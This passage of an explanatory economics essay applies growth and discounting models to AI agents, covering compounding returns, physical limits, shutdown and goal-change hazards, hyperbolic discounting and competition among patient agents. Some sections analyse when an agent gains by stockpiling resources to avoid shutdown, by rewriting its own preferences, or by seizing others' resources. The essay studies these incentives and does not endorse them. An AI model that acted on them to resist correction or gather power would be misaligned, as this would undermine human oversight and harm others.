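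The planner's default discount rate is 5 per cent, within a range of 3 to 7, and its default curvature is 1.45, within a range of 1 to 6. *GATE* says only that changing either one alters how aggressively the planner invests, but the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives a rough size for the effect. At a return of 59 per cent, the middle figure from Binder's table, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent lowers growth from 39 to 36 per cent a year. Raising the curvature from 1 to 6 lowers it from 54 to 9 per cent.

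*GATE*'s planner may be too impatient. Its discount rate range of 3 to 7 per cent comes from rates that developed countries apply to future consumption. Such rates normally include an allowance for people becoming richer, but *GATE* applies them to value. If consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and the curvature is 1.45, a 5 per cent rate on consumption corresponds to only about 2 per cent on value. At high returns, this mistake would change growth very little.

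The cost of expanding quickly has a larger effect. In *GATE*, an economy that adds 10 per cent to its ordinary capital in a year pays 5 per cent more than the normal price for it, and one that adds 100 per cent pays 50 per cent more. The cost rises even more steeply for chips. A planner that expands quickly therefore earns a lower return than one that expands gradually.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, gets much lower growth from a different kind of model. He compares a world in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers with one in which AI only assists them, running many simulations of each from 2025 to 2045. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The best predictors of the difference are how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and the share of output that goes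 into computing power. This share is an input to the model, whereas *GATE*'s planner chooses it. Much of the disagreement about growth may therefore come from different assumptions about how much people will reinvest, as well as how productive AI will be.

### The return one agent can capture

*GATE*'s planner counts the benefits of research to everyone. A company or an AI system that discovers a better algorithm keeps only part of the gain, because others can copy it. *GATE* has an optional setting that accounts for this by making the planner underestimate how productive research is. The planner then invests less, and it doesn't change its plan even when research turns out better than expected. Such spillovers, and doubt about whether AI will ever automate all work, could each explain part of the gap between $25 trillion and what investors actually spend.

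Physical equipment is different because whoever owns a robot factory can keep or sell what it makes. An owner of ordinary capital in Binder's economy could therefore earn close to the full 45 to 95 per cent a year, before taxes and the cost of protecting the capital. An AI system that cannot own or control anything earns no return for itself, however productive it is, because the gains go to its operator.

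The first robots could earn far more than later ones. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks, as long as human wages set the price of that work. He also estimates that robots and computing could eventually replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the present wage. If competition pushed the price of work that low, the same robot would take at least 17 months to pay for itself. An early return of several hundred per cent a year is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent's resources could compound over many doublings.

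Unlike a whole economy, a small agent can grow without lowering its own return, because its purchases hardly affect prices. If an agent owned a millionth of the world's capital and the rest did not grow, this would hold for most of the nearly 20 doublings it would take for its holdings to match everyone else's.

### If resources double every year

Doubling every year corresponds to a continuous return of 69.3 per cent. The resources of an agent with logarithmic utility then grow as long as its discount rate is lower than that, meaning that the weight it gives to the future falls by less than half each year. The table compares this case with the 5 per cent return that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for human economies.

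| Discount rate | Weight halves in | Doubling time, return of 5% | Doubling time, return of 69.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 14 years | 12.0 months |
| 3% | 23 years | 35 years | 12.5 months |
| 20% | 3.5 years | stock shrinks | 17 months |
| 50% | 17 months | stock shrinks | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 10 months | stock shrinks | stock shrinks |

The first two rows use Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The difference between them greatly affects growth at a return of 5 per cent, but changes the doubling time by only about two weeks when resources can double every year. Curvature still matters in that case, since with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the stock takes about 25 months to double.

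Reinvesting can be worthwhile even if the high return is temporary. Suppose resources can double yearly for only five years, after which the return falls to 3 per cent. For an agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 per cent, reinvesting optimally during those five years is worth as much as living off the return with 14 times as many resources to use every year, for ever.

A short horizon can still prevent growth. At this return, even an agent that does not discount the future needs a horizon of more than about 17 months for reinvestment to be worthwhile. An AI system that cares only about finishing a task this week would reinvest only if its resources could double in less than five days.

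### Physical limits

Yearly doubling would soon run into limits on Earth. Binder's figures imply that covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present world energy use, which allows between eight and nine doublings. The Sun's whole output would allow about 44 doublings from present use.

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines how an advanced civilisation could reach that scale. In their scenario, machines mine Mercury to build solar collectors, whose energy powers more mining. They estimated that this feedback loop could take the planet apart in about 31 years. They also estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, which is where the title comes from.

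Beyond the solar system, the speed of travel sets the limit. If an agent expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows as the cube of the time t since it set out. The proportional growth rate is therefore

growth rate = 3/t

The growth rate doesn't depend on the agent's speed, so even an agent travelling at nearly the speed of light cannot keep growing exponentially. If resources are evenly spread, growth is 30 per cent a year after ten years, 2 per cent after 150 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Each doubling takes about 26 per cent of the time elapsed before it began. In the Milky Way, growth would eventually slow to about 2/t a year, where t is the elapsed time in years, because the galaxy is a fairly thin disc. If value is logarithmic in resources, it rises by the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, rather than every year as it would under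 exponential growth.

An agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent might keep expanding after 150 years, because the formula gives the growth of everything it has reached, not the return on sending one more probe. A probe that takes few resources to build and launch and can claim a whole star system may be worth sending even when total growth is very slow.

Patience becomes decisive again over longer distances, because the agent has to wait for the probe to arrive. A trip to the nearest star at half the speed of light takes less than nine years, and an agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent would still give value on arrival 84 per cent of the weight it gives value today. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the weight would halve about 3,600 times before a probe got there, so the agent would have practically no reason to send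 one, however few resources it needed.

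## What makes up an agent's discount rate

An agent's choices depend on its *effective discount rate*, which adds hazards such as shutdown to the agent's own impatience. The examples so far have treated the discount rate as a single number that belongs to the agent's goal, but an agent that values all years equally may still act impatiently if it expects someone to shut it down.

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three sources. The first is pure impatience, which most economists and psychologists assume without explaining. The second is the risk that the agent will die or the reward will perish before the agent can collect it. The third is a change in the standard of value, as when inflation reduces what a sum of money will buy.

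Biologists who study the timing of growth and reproduction can explain discounting without assuming pure impatience. An animal that puts off breeding may die first, and if the population is growing, offspring born later will make up a smaller share of it. With mortality of 5 per cent a year and population growth of 2 per cent, natural selection favours animals that act as if they discounted later offspring at 7 per cent a year.

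A moving standard can make an agent more or less patient, depending on the curvature of its value function. Suppose an agent cares about its use as a share of world output, and output grows at 4 per cent a year. If value is logarithmic in that share, output growth takes the same amount off a given year's value under every plan, so the best plan stays the same. At a curvature of 0.5, the moving standard adds 2 percentage points to the effective discount rate, while at a curvature of 2 it subtracts 4. In the animal's case, population growth scales down the value of each offspring directly, so the full 2 per cent is added to the discount rate whatever the curvature.

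### Why behaviour does not reveal patience

Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for when to stop waiting, only the difference between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate matters, so raising both by the same amount has no observable effect. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so someone equally patient about both would still appear to discount food faster.

One model of retirement has four groups of workers with different levels of education and the same risk of death. More educated workers retire later because their wages keep rising for longer. A researcher who inferred patience from retirement ages would wrongly conclude that the groups differ in patience.

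Experiments on people usually find steep discounting. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis in which adults discounted at about 33 per cent a year on average. Mortality explains little of this. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, it predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals. Some of the remainder may reflect circumstances rather than pure impatience.

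Poverty can make an agent's discount rate look higher than it is. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and gets value only from what it consumes above a subsistence level. With a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, its consumption grows at nearly 8 per cent a year when it is rich, but at only 1.6 per cent when it consumes just a quarter more than subsistence, because it has little to spare. An observer who did not know about the subsistence level would put the poor agent's discount rate at 8.4 per cent.

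For a logarithmic agent with a constant return and no such minimum, observing both growth and use helps separate the return from the discount rate. An agent growing at 3 per cent a year must be earning 10 per cent if it uses 7 per cent of its stock each year, but only 5 per cent if it uses 2 per cent. The 7 per cent could be pure impatience, or it could be 2 per cent impatience and a 5 per cent hazard. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the hazard and see whether the agent's use changed too. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend experiments that vary hazards separately from the growth of rewards.

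### Hazard to the agent

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, brought mortality into the theory of saving by weighting the value of later consumption by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, an agent has a probability of e^(−λt) of still operating after t years. Multiplying this by the weight from pure impatience, e^(−ρt), gives e^(−(ρ + λ)t). The two rates therefore add up, and the Keynes–Ramsey rule becomes

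g = (r − ρ − λ)/θ

A logarithmic agent with a return of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent uses 2 per cent of its stock a year, so the stock grows by 8 per cent. A hazard of 5 per cent a year raises the share it uses to 7 per cent and cuts growth to 3 per cent. The stock then takes about 23 years to double, and the agent has less than a one in three chance of lasting that long. With a hazard of 9 per cent, the agent uses 11 per cent a year and its stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year.

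Shutdown is the obvious hazard for an AI system, but replacement or a change of goals can have the same effect. If someone changes the agent's goal, its resources will serve the new goal and be lost to the old one. The hazard matters less when the return is high. If resources could double every year, a hazard of 5 per cent would lengthen the agent's doubling time only from 12.4 to 13.4 months.

A known end date, unlike a hazard, does not add to an agent's discount rate. Growiec and Prettner show that if people knew exactly when humanity would die out, that date would set their planning horizon but would not make them discount the years before it more heavily.

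The hazard also matters less if a successor with the same goal inherits the stock. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts for both their own death and human extinction. A family of constant size that values every generation's consumption equally discounts only for extinction, because births make up for deaths. By the same reasoning, suppose an agent has pure impatience of 2 per cent, a 5 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a like-minded successor, and a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the whole line ends. Its effective discount rate would be 2.5 per cent rather than 7.5 per cent.

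Insurance can offset the hazard too. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* considers a person who discounts only for the risk of death and can buy annuities at fair prices. While the buyer lives, an annuity pays more than an ordinary investment, because the seller keeps the capital when the buyer dies. At a hazard of 5 per cent, a fair annuity would earn the agent 15 per cent a year instead of 10. The agent would still use 7 per cent of its stock, but the stock would grow at 8 per cent, the same rate as without the hazard.

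### Hazard to the holdings

Some dangers, such as accidents, theft or seizure by rivals, threaten an agent's stock but not the agent itself. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing half its stock. As with a volatile return, an agent with logarithmic utility still uses 2 per cent of its stock a year, because losing half lowers the value of every later year by the same 0.69 whatever its plan.

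Its realised growth does suffer. If the agent loses a fraction f of its stock at a rate of λ times a year, then

typical growth rate = r − ρ + λ × ln(1 − f)

The last term is negative. The table compares dangers that each have a 5 per cent chance of striking in any year.

| Danger | Share of stock used each year | Growth while nothing happens | Typical long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 8% | 8% |
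| Shutdown of the agent | 7% | 3% | 3%, until shutdown |
| Loss of half the stock | 2% | 8% | 4.5% |
| Loss of 90% of the stock | 2% | 8% | −3.5% |

An agent that risks losing 90 per cent of its stock reinvests four-fifths of its income, even though the stock typically shrinks. Using more of the income would make the stock shrink faster. An observer who saw only a few years without such a loss could easily tell this agent from one that faced a risk of shutdown, but not from one that faced no risk.

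The formula fails if the agent can lose everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such an agent needs some fallback, or its goal must assign a finite value to having nothing.

At other curvatures, a risk to the stock changes how much the agent uses, just as a volatile return does. A 5 per cent chance of losing half the stock leads an agent with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent to cut its use from 6 to 3.5 per cent of the stock. The same risk leads an agent with a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of 7 per cent to raise its use from 4 to 6.9 per cent.

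### When resources buy safety

An agent may be able to protect itself from danger by spending resources, for example on backups, guards or lawyers. Danger can then make it accumulate more than it would if it were safe.

An agent with logarithmic utility, a stock of 100, a 10 per cent return and a 10 per cent discount rate uses 10 units a year when it faces no hazard, so its stock stays at 100. If it faces an unavoidable 5 per cent hazard of shutdown, it uses 15 units in the first year and its stock shrinks. Suppose instead that the hazard disappears for as long as the agent holds at least 150 units, and that shutdown is as bad for it as using only 1 unit a year. Its best plan is then to cut its use to 6 units a year or less, reach 150 in about seven years and stay there, with a stock 50 per cent larger than it would have held without the hazard.

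If safety required 200 units, the agent would do better to give up on reaching it and use 15 units a year straight away. It would also give up on reaching 150 if shutdown were no worse for it than using 8 units a year. When the agent can use resources to become safer, the value of being shut down determines how much safety is worth to it. That value has no effect on the best plan if the hazard is fixed, because the agent cannot change its chances of being shut down.

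*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose survival depends on their holdings. Each agent's budget rises or falls as it acts, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. Its goal is to collect as much as possible before a fixed date.

An agent with a low budget takes more risk when it has few rounds left than when it has many. In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if it runs out. Asking for more detail always adds 1 point. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 points and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 points and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, at 7 points. But with 10 points and one round left, the assistant prefers the very detailed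 answer, because it cannot lose more than the 10 points it has. With a low budget and many rounds left, it builds up satisfaction slowly by asking for more detail, then switches to the moderate answer once its budget is large enough.

Growiec and Prettner seem to reach the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and so less willing to invest, even in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner treat the risk as given, whereas in the examples above an agent's holdings made it safer. They allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

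That exception seems to cover most of the cases that matter, since nobody would pay for prevention that they expected to fail. The benefit of a measure depends on how much of the danger it removes. Suppose value flows at a constant rate and pure impatience is 2 per cent a year. Eliminating a hazard of 1 per cent a year adds as much value as about 17 undiscounted years, while eliminating a hazard of 10 per cent adds 42, so a complete remedy is worth more when the danger is greater. But taking one percentage point off a hazard of 10 per cent adds less than one year, because the remaining danger would probably end the flow soon anyway. Growiec and Prettner's paradox therefore applies best to small reductions in a large hazard.

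### Hazards of unknown size

An agent rarely knows how much danger it is in. If it averages over several possible hazard rates, it discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. This is because it can collect a reward in 40 years only if it survives until then, and if it survives that long, its hazard rate was probably low.

Tannira and Bettencourt give a formula for hazards that follow a gamma distribution, a common family of bell-shaped and skewed curves. If the average hazard is m and a number n measures how closely the possible hazards cluster around it, the discount rate at a delay of τ years is

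m/(1 + mτ/n)

When n is very large, the agent is almost sure of its hazard, and its discount rate is constant. When n is 1, the weight on value at a delay of τ is 1/(1 + mτ). This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists often use to describe people and animals. If the average hazard m is 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is 10 per cent for the immediate future, 5 per cent at a delay of ten years and 2 per cent at 40 years.

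Uncertainty about the hazard can determine whether an agent's stock grows or shrinks. With 2 per cent of pure impatience and a return of 10 per cent, a logarithmic agent that knew its hazard was 10 per cent would run its stock down by 2 per cent a year. If it knew only that its hazard averaged 10 per cent, with n equal to 1, it would at first use 6.7 per cent of its stock a year, and the stock would grow by 3.3 per cent a year. It would use less because it saves mainly for the futures in which the hazard turns out to be low.

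The longer the agent survives, the lower its estimate of the average hazard. After ten years it estimates 5 per cent and uses 4.8 per cent of its stock. After 40 years it estimates 2 per cent and uses 3.4 per cent of its stock, which is growing at 6.6 per cent a year. Its goal has not changed, but an observer would see it become steadily more patient.

### Plans an agent later abandons

Suppose the same hyperbola describes an agent's preferences instead of its beliefs. The agent then gives value ten years away half the weight of value now, however long it has already survived.

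Leaving pure impatience aside, suppose this agent must choose between 100 units of value in 20 years and 150 units in 30 years. It gives value 20 years away a weight of a third and value 30 years away a weight of a quarter, so the two options are worth about 33 and 37.5 to it now, and it plans to wait for the larger amount. After 20 years, the 100 units are available immediately, but the 150 are still ten years away. The agent gives value at that distance a weight of a half, so the 150 units are worth only 75 to it, and it abandons its plan and takes the 100.

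An agent whose identical hyperbola came only from uncertainty about its hazard would keep to the plan. After surviving 20 years, it would expect less danger and weight value ten years away at three-quarters, so the 150 units would be worth 112.5. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, note that for agents that maximise expected value, revising probabilities correctly is equivalent to this kind of consistency.

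Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed conflicts between an agent's present plans and its later choices. If an agent weights later value only by how long it is delayed, it will keep to its plans only if its discount rate is the same at every delay. Otherwise it may fail to notice the conflict and become what Strotz called a spendthrift, repeatedly resolving to start saving next month. An agent that notices the conflict may bind itself in advance, as Strotz did when he had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned on earlier payments. If it cannot bind itself, it can choose the best plan that it will actually follow.

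Barro (1999), in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, worked out what that plan is for a logarithmic agent. The agent uses a constant share of its wealth:

share used = 1/(total weight on all future years)

An agent that gives everything after the near future less than its normal weight behaves exactly like an agent with one constant discount rate, higher than the first agent's long-run rate. If the reduced weight is half to two-thirds of normal, a long-run rate of 2 per cent becomes an effective rate of 3 to 4 per cent. Nobody could detect the difference between the two agents by looking only at saving and growth.

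The agent with hyperbolic preferences and 2 per cent pure impatience would use 6.7 per cent of its stock every year. Its stock would grow at a constant 3.3 per cent a year, whereas growth would accelerate for the agent that learned about its hazard. Strotz concluded that an agent with hyperbolic preferences would act on the rate it applies to the immediate future. Here that rate is 12 per cent, which would make the stock shrink. Barro's rate is an average over all delays, so it also reflects the agent's patience about the distant future.

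A logarithmic agent saves the same share whether or not it foresees that it will change its mind. Groneck and colleagues credit this result to Robert Pollak, who proved it in 1968, and extend it to other curvatures. They find that an agent that foresees the change saves a larger share than one that does not if curvature is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. This holds for any pattern of discounting, but it can fail when the agent has risky income from work or cannot borrow.

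An early simulation shows how much reward an agent can lose because of the conflict. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, gave an agent complete knowledge of a very simple world. At each of 200 steps, it could take a reward of 4 or move along a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. With a constant discount rate, it always kept to its plans, and it pursued the large reward if it was patient enough. With one version of hyperbolic discounting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It never set off and collected 792 points instead of the 33,000 available.

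The other hyperbolic versions produced no such conflict. Lamont and colleagues also report that raising one parameter made the agent more far-sighted, although their formula implies that it should make the agent less patient. The simulation is therefore better evidence that endless procrastination is possible than of when to expect it.

Another test used weights that depended on the date of a reward instead of its delay. The agent with these weights took small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the large ones, and collected 15,412 points. It became more patient over time without contradicting its earlier plans.

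### Whether a capable agent would rewrite its discounting

An agent that could change its own preferences could end the conflict by fixing the weight it gives to each date. The logarithmic agent with hyperbolic preferences has good reason to do so, because by its present weights the change is worth as much as using 17 per cent more resources at every date. Its stock would then grow just like that of the agent that learned about its hazard, at 3.3 per cent a year at first and eventually at nearly 8 per cent.

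Households gain less from being able to bind their later choices when their discount rate for the immediate future is only slightly above their long-run rate. Barro estimates that this ability is worth 26 per cent of their starting capital when the difference is 50 percentage points, 1.4 per cent when it is 20 points, and almost nothing when it is 10 points.

Rewriting its preferences also makes an agent consistent, but not necessarily patient. An agent with a constant discount rate of 15 per cent has no conflict with its later self, so it has no such conflict to resolve by changing. An agent with hyperbolic preferences would keep both its impatience about the present and its patience about later years in the new discount weights. In Barro's most extreme example, households that suddenly gain the ability to commit raise their consumption by 76 per cent at first. Their capital falls below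 the level it would otherwise have reached, overtakes it after about five years and ends up 96 per cent higher. The initial jump in consumption depends on changes in wages and interest rates across the whole economy. A single agent with logarithmic utility, a constant return and no wages would consume the same amount on the first day whether or not it rewrote its preferences.

Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than they might because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep their options open. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fix a spending schedule decades ahead, but a weaker reason not to change the discount weights, because an agent with new weights can still respond to new information.

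An agent's makers could also change its discounting. Strotz suspected that most people are born with inconsistent preferences and that their upbringing teaches them to plan consistently. In some people this training changes what they want, but others only learn to behave as if it had, and they occasionally binge. Consistent behaviour over a long period may therefore be poor evidence that an agent's underlying preferences are consistent.

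If rewriting takes effort now and brings its benefits later, the agent might keep putting it off, as the simulated agent did with the large reward. This is most likely when the agent would lose little by a short delay, as the logarithmic agent in the example would by waiting a day. Even a small immediate effort might be enough to make that agent postpone the change again each day.

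## Growth among rivals with different patience

So far, we have assumed that an agent can expect to use what it saves later, barring accident or theft. When several agents draw on the same stock, some of what one agent saves goes to the others, so they may run the stock down even if all of them are patient. If each agent instead has a secure stock of its own, the most patient one tends to end up with nearly everything, though this can take centuries and many things can prevent it.

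### Sharing one stock

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters. Each country values its catch logarithmically and takes the other's fishing into account. If the countries leave an amount W in the water, it grows to W^α by the next season, on a scale where the unfished stock is 1. Here α is between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor.

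A country fishing alone would leave a share α × γ of the fish, as in Brock and Mirman's model. If α × γ is 0.9, it takes 10 per cent each season, or one fish for every nine it leaves. A rival doesn't change this ratio, because the rival will take a fixed share of next season's stock, which reduces the value the country gets by the same amount however large the stock is. But now each country takes one fish for every nine left in the water, so together they catch two out of every 11, or about 18 per cent.

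The countries overfish because neither counts what the other loses when fewer fish remain. If they maximised their combined value, each would take 5 per cent. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the total catch for any number of rivals, M. When α × γ is 0.9, it is

share taken = M/(M + 9)

Five rivals take 36 per cent and ten take 53 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.96, a sole owner would keep the stock at 21 per cent of its unfished level, while two rivals would reduce it to 5 per cent. Together, the two rivals would then catch less than half as much as the sole owner.

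Expectations about a rival can make this worse. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, let each country's demand for fish grow over time. A country takes less now if it expects its own demand to grow, to save fish for later, but takes more if it expects its rival's demand to grow, because it expects less to be left.

The same reasoning applies to a shared stock with a constant return. Each agent with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction of the stock each year equal to its own discount rate, as it would alone. If the return is 10 per cent and each agent's discount rate is 2 per cent, the stock grows at 8 per cent a year with one agent and 6 per cent with two. With five agents it doesn't grow at all, and an observer who mistook them for a single owner would infer a discount rate of 10 per cent.

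Two such agents would both gain if each used 1 per cent of the stock instead of 2. At any return and any shared discount rate, halving their use benefits each agent as much as using 36 per cent more at every date would. But each would do better still if it broke an agreement to do this while the other kept to it. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite an earlier result that, with constant discount rates, no agreement among more than two countries is stable if all of them choose their catches at the same time. They find that a strong bias towards the present can make an agreement among all the countries stable. In these models a country's catch depends only on the present stock, so countries cannot punish one another for past overfishing. In other studies, threats or payments sustain cooperation.

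Sharing a stock also removes the reward for patience. Breton and Keoula (2014) find that differences in discount rates significantly affect how countries divide the fish. In the constant-return case, if one agent has a discount rate of 2 per cent and the other 5 per cent, together they use 7 per cent of the stock each year, and the impatient agent gets five-sevenths of that amount for as long as they share.

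### Seizing resources and investing in them

An impatient agent reinvests less than a patient one, but it may be more willing to take what others have built up. Suppose an agent can seize enough to enlarge its stock by half at once. Others then refuse to deal with it, which lowers its return from 10 to 9 per cent for ever. For a logarithmic agent, the seizure is worthwhile if

ln(1.5) > 0.01/ρ

The seizure benefits an agent with any discount rate above about 2.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, it is worth the same to the agent as 23 per cent more use at every date. At 2 per cent, it is as bad as losing 9 per cent of its use. An impatient agent can therefore still do harm, since an agent with little interest in growth may also care little about the later costs of taking things.

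In this example the gain comes before the loss, but many seizures need preparation, which reverses the order. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) analyses a game between farmers, who produce, and sheriffs, who live partly by threats. A sheriff invests in the means of punishment and demands a payment. The farmer plants a crop and decides whether to pay, and the sheriff later punishes a farmer who refuses.

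Patient sheriffs are more dangerous because they invest more in coercion. If quadrupling an investment only doubles its effect, a sheriff with a discount factor of 0.5 invests a quarter as much as one who doesn't discount, and demands half as much. Impatience protects farmers from these demands because they care less about later punishment. The sheriff demands only a quarter as much from a farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 as from one who doesn't discount, but the impatient farmer also plants less and harvests half as much.

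Levine and colleagues then let the more successful types become more common. Sheriffs evolve towards complete patience, while some impatience can persist among farmers if sheriffs can tell how patient each farmer is. Society would do better with patient farmers, who produce more, and impatient sheriffs, who waste less on coercion.

So whether patience restrains an agent from seizing resources depends on when the costs come. An impatient agent is less likely to spend years preparing to take something, but threats of later punishment are also less likely to deter it. The field studies of fishing that Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite have mixed results. In Brazil, Fehr and Leibbrandt found that impatient shrimp fishermen used equipment more likely to deplete the fishing grounds. In Zanzibar, Javaid and colleagues found that impatient fishermen caught less, perhaps because they had invested less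 in equipment.

### How fast a patient agent overtakes

Now suppose that two logarithmic agents have separate, secure stocks and earn the same return of 10 per cent. One has a discount rate of 2 per cent and the other 5 per cent, so their stocks grow at 8 and 5 per cent a year. The ratio of the patient agent's stock to the other's therefore grows at 3 per cent a year. If the patient agent starts with 1 per cent of their joint resources, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes

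ln(99)/0.03 ≈ 153 years

It takes another 153 years to reach 99 per cent. Because the patient agent uses a smaller share of its stock, it doesn't use more than the other agent until about year 184. If both agents had a curvature of 2, the gap between their growth rates would halve and parity would take about 306 years.

The return cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other, so it does not change these times, but it does affect how much the agents must grow before they reach parity. At a return of 10 per cent, their joint resources would have to double about 12 times. Covering all the Earth's land with solar panels would allow only eight or nine doublings of energy use, so the agents could reach physical limits while the impatient one still held most of the resources.

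In this example, the impatient agent's stock of resources doubles every 14 years, even though its share of the total falls towards zero. The stock would shrink only if the return fell below the agent's discount rate.

### The thrifty and the improvident

Ramsey considered that possibility at the end of his 1928 paper. He imagined families that live forever and have different discount rates, in an economy where the interest rate depends on the amount of capital. Families with discount rates below the interest rate keep raising their spending and the others keep cutting theirs, so society eventually divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

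Ramsey's thrifty class can have many members because bliss is finite. Members stop saving once they reach it, so the interest rate can stay above all their discount rates. Without such a limit, the most patient family keeps saving and pushes the interest rate down to that family's discount rate. The return is then too low to make waiting worthwhile for any other family.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that earn wages and cannot borrow. His economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, explains why. A household holds a constant, positive amount of wealth only if the interest rate equals its discount rate, and one interest rate cannot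 equal several different discount rates.

A household can own all the capital without doing all the consuming, because other households still earn wages. In the earlier economy, output is √W and 5 per cent of the stock wears out each year. Suppose half of output goes to wages and two households supply equal labour, with discount rates of 1 and 5 per cent. The patient household ends up owning the whole stock of 69, but most of the income from it goes to replacing what wears out. That household consumes 2.78 units a year, while the one that owns nothing still consumes 2.08, or 43 per cent of the total.

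The limit on borrowing protects the impatient household. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, describe a result by Truman Bewley for markets in which households can borrow against future wages. After some finite time, all but the most patient household consume nothing, because they have already spent their future wages. An agent that lives entirely off its stock of resources has no wages to protect it, even if it cannot borrow.

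Becker's result describes a steady state but doesn't show whether an economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger prove that it does when time is continuous, and that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. When time comes in separate periods, capital can fluctuate without settling down, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

### Accurate beliefs as a substitute for patience

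Markets also move wealth toward agents who predict events better. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders who can bet on every possible outcome. Traders with logarithmic utility divide the wealth they don't consume among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Wealth then flows to those who assigned the highest probabilities to what happened.

Each trader has a *survival index*, which is the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of the error in its beliefs. This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of true to believed probability, averaged using the true probabilities. If total resources are bounded, any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

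Suppose the agents with discount rates of 2 and 5 per cent bet once a year on a fair coin, and the impatient agent knows that it is fair. If the patient agent thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance, its error is about 0.02, which lowers its index as much as adding 2 percentage points to its discount rate would. It still has the higher index. If it thinks the chance is more than about 62 per cent, the impatient agent survives and the patient one vanishes. Beliefs matter much more when bets are frequent. With one bet a month, believing in a 60 per cent chance would have the same effect as adding about 24 percentage points to the patient agent's annual discount rate.

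Curvature has no effect on survival in this model, but it does when the economy grows. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* is one study that finds this: *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) has a survival index that includes risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy. The Keynes–Ramsey rule shows why. If total use grows at rate g and beliefs are accurate, the agent that survives is the one with the lowest value of

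ρ + θ × g

Suppose the patient agent has a curvature of 2 and the impatient one a curvature of 1. With no growth, the sums are 2 and 5 per cent, so the patient agent survives. At 5 per cent growth, they are 12 and 10 per cent, so the impatient agent survives instead. The survivor changes when growth passes 3 per cent a year. At the much higher rates that Binder considers for an automated economy, small differences in curvature could outweigh large differences in patience. If growth were 50 per cent a year, adding 0.1 to curvature would have the same effect as adding 5 percentage points to the discount rate.

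These results also depend on traders being able to bet on every outcome. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when some bets are unavailable, and that the shape of the payoff can then affect who survives. Their later review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), adds that this selection can also fail when patience and beliefs are correlated, for example when the most patient traders have the least accurate beliefs.

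### What could cancel the advantage of patience

In the example that took 153 years, the patient agent's only advantage was 3 percentage points of growth a year. The table shows how large each disadvantage would have to be to cancel that advantage if only the patient agent faced it.

| Disadvantage | Size that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|
| Tax on its stock | 3% a year |
| Theft of half its stock | once every 23 years on average |
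| Lower return | 7% instead of 10% |
| Wrong belief about a fair coin, with one bet a year | 62% chance of heads |

Taxing both agents at the same rate would slow their growth equally and leave the time to parity unchanged. Taxing only the richer agent would at first help the patient one, which starts out poor. If whichever agent held more paid 3 per cent of its stock a year, the two would reach parity in about 77 years and then stay level. Suen notes that progressive taxes can also prevent one household from owning everything in Becker's model.

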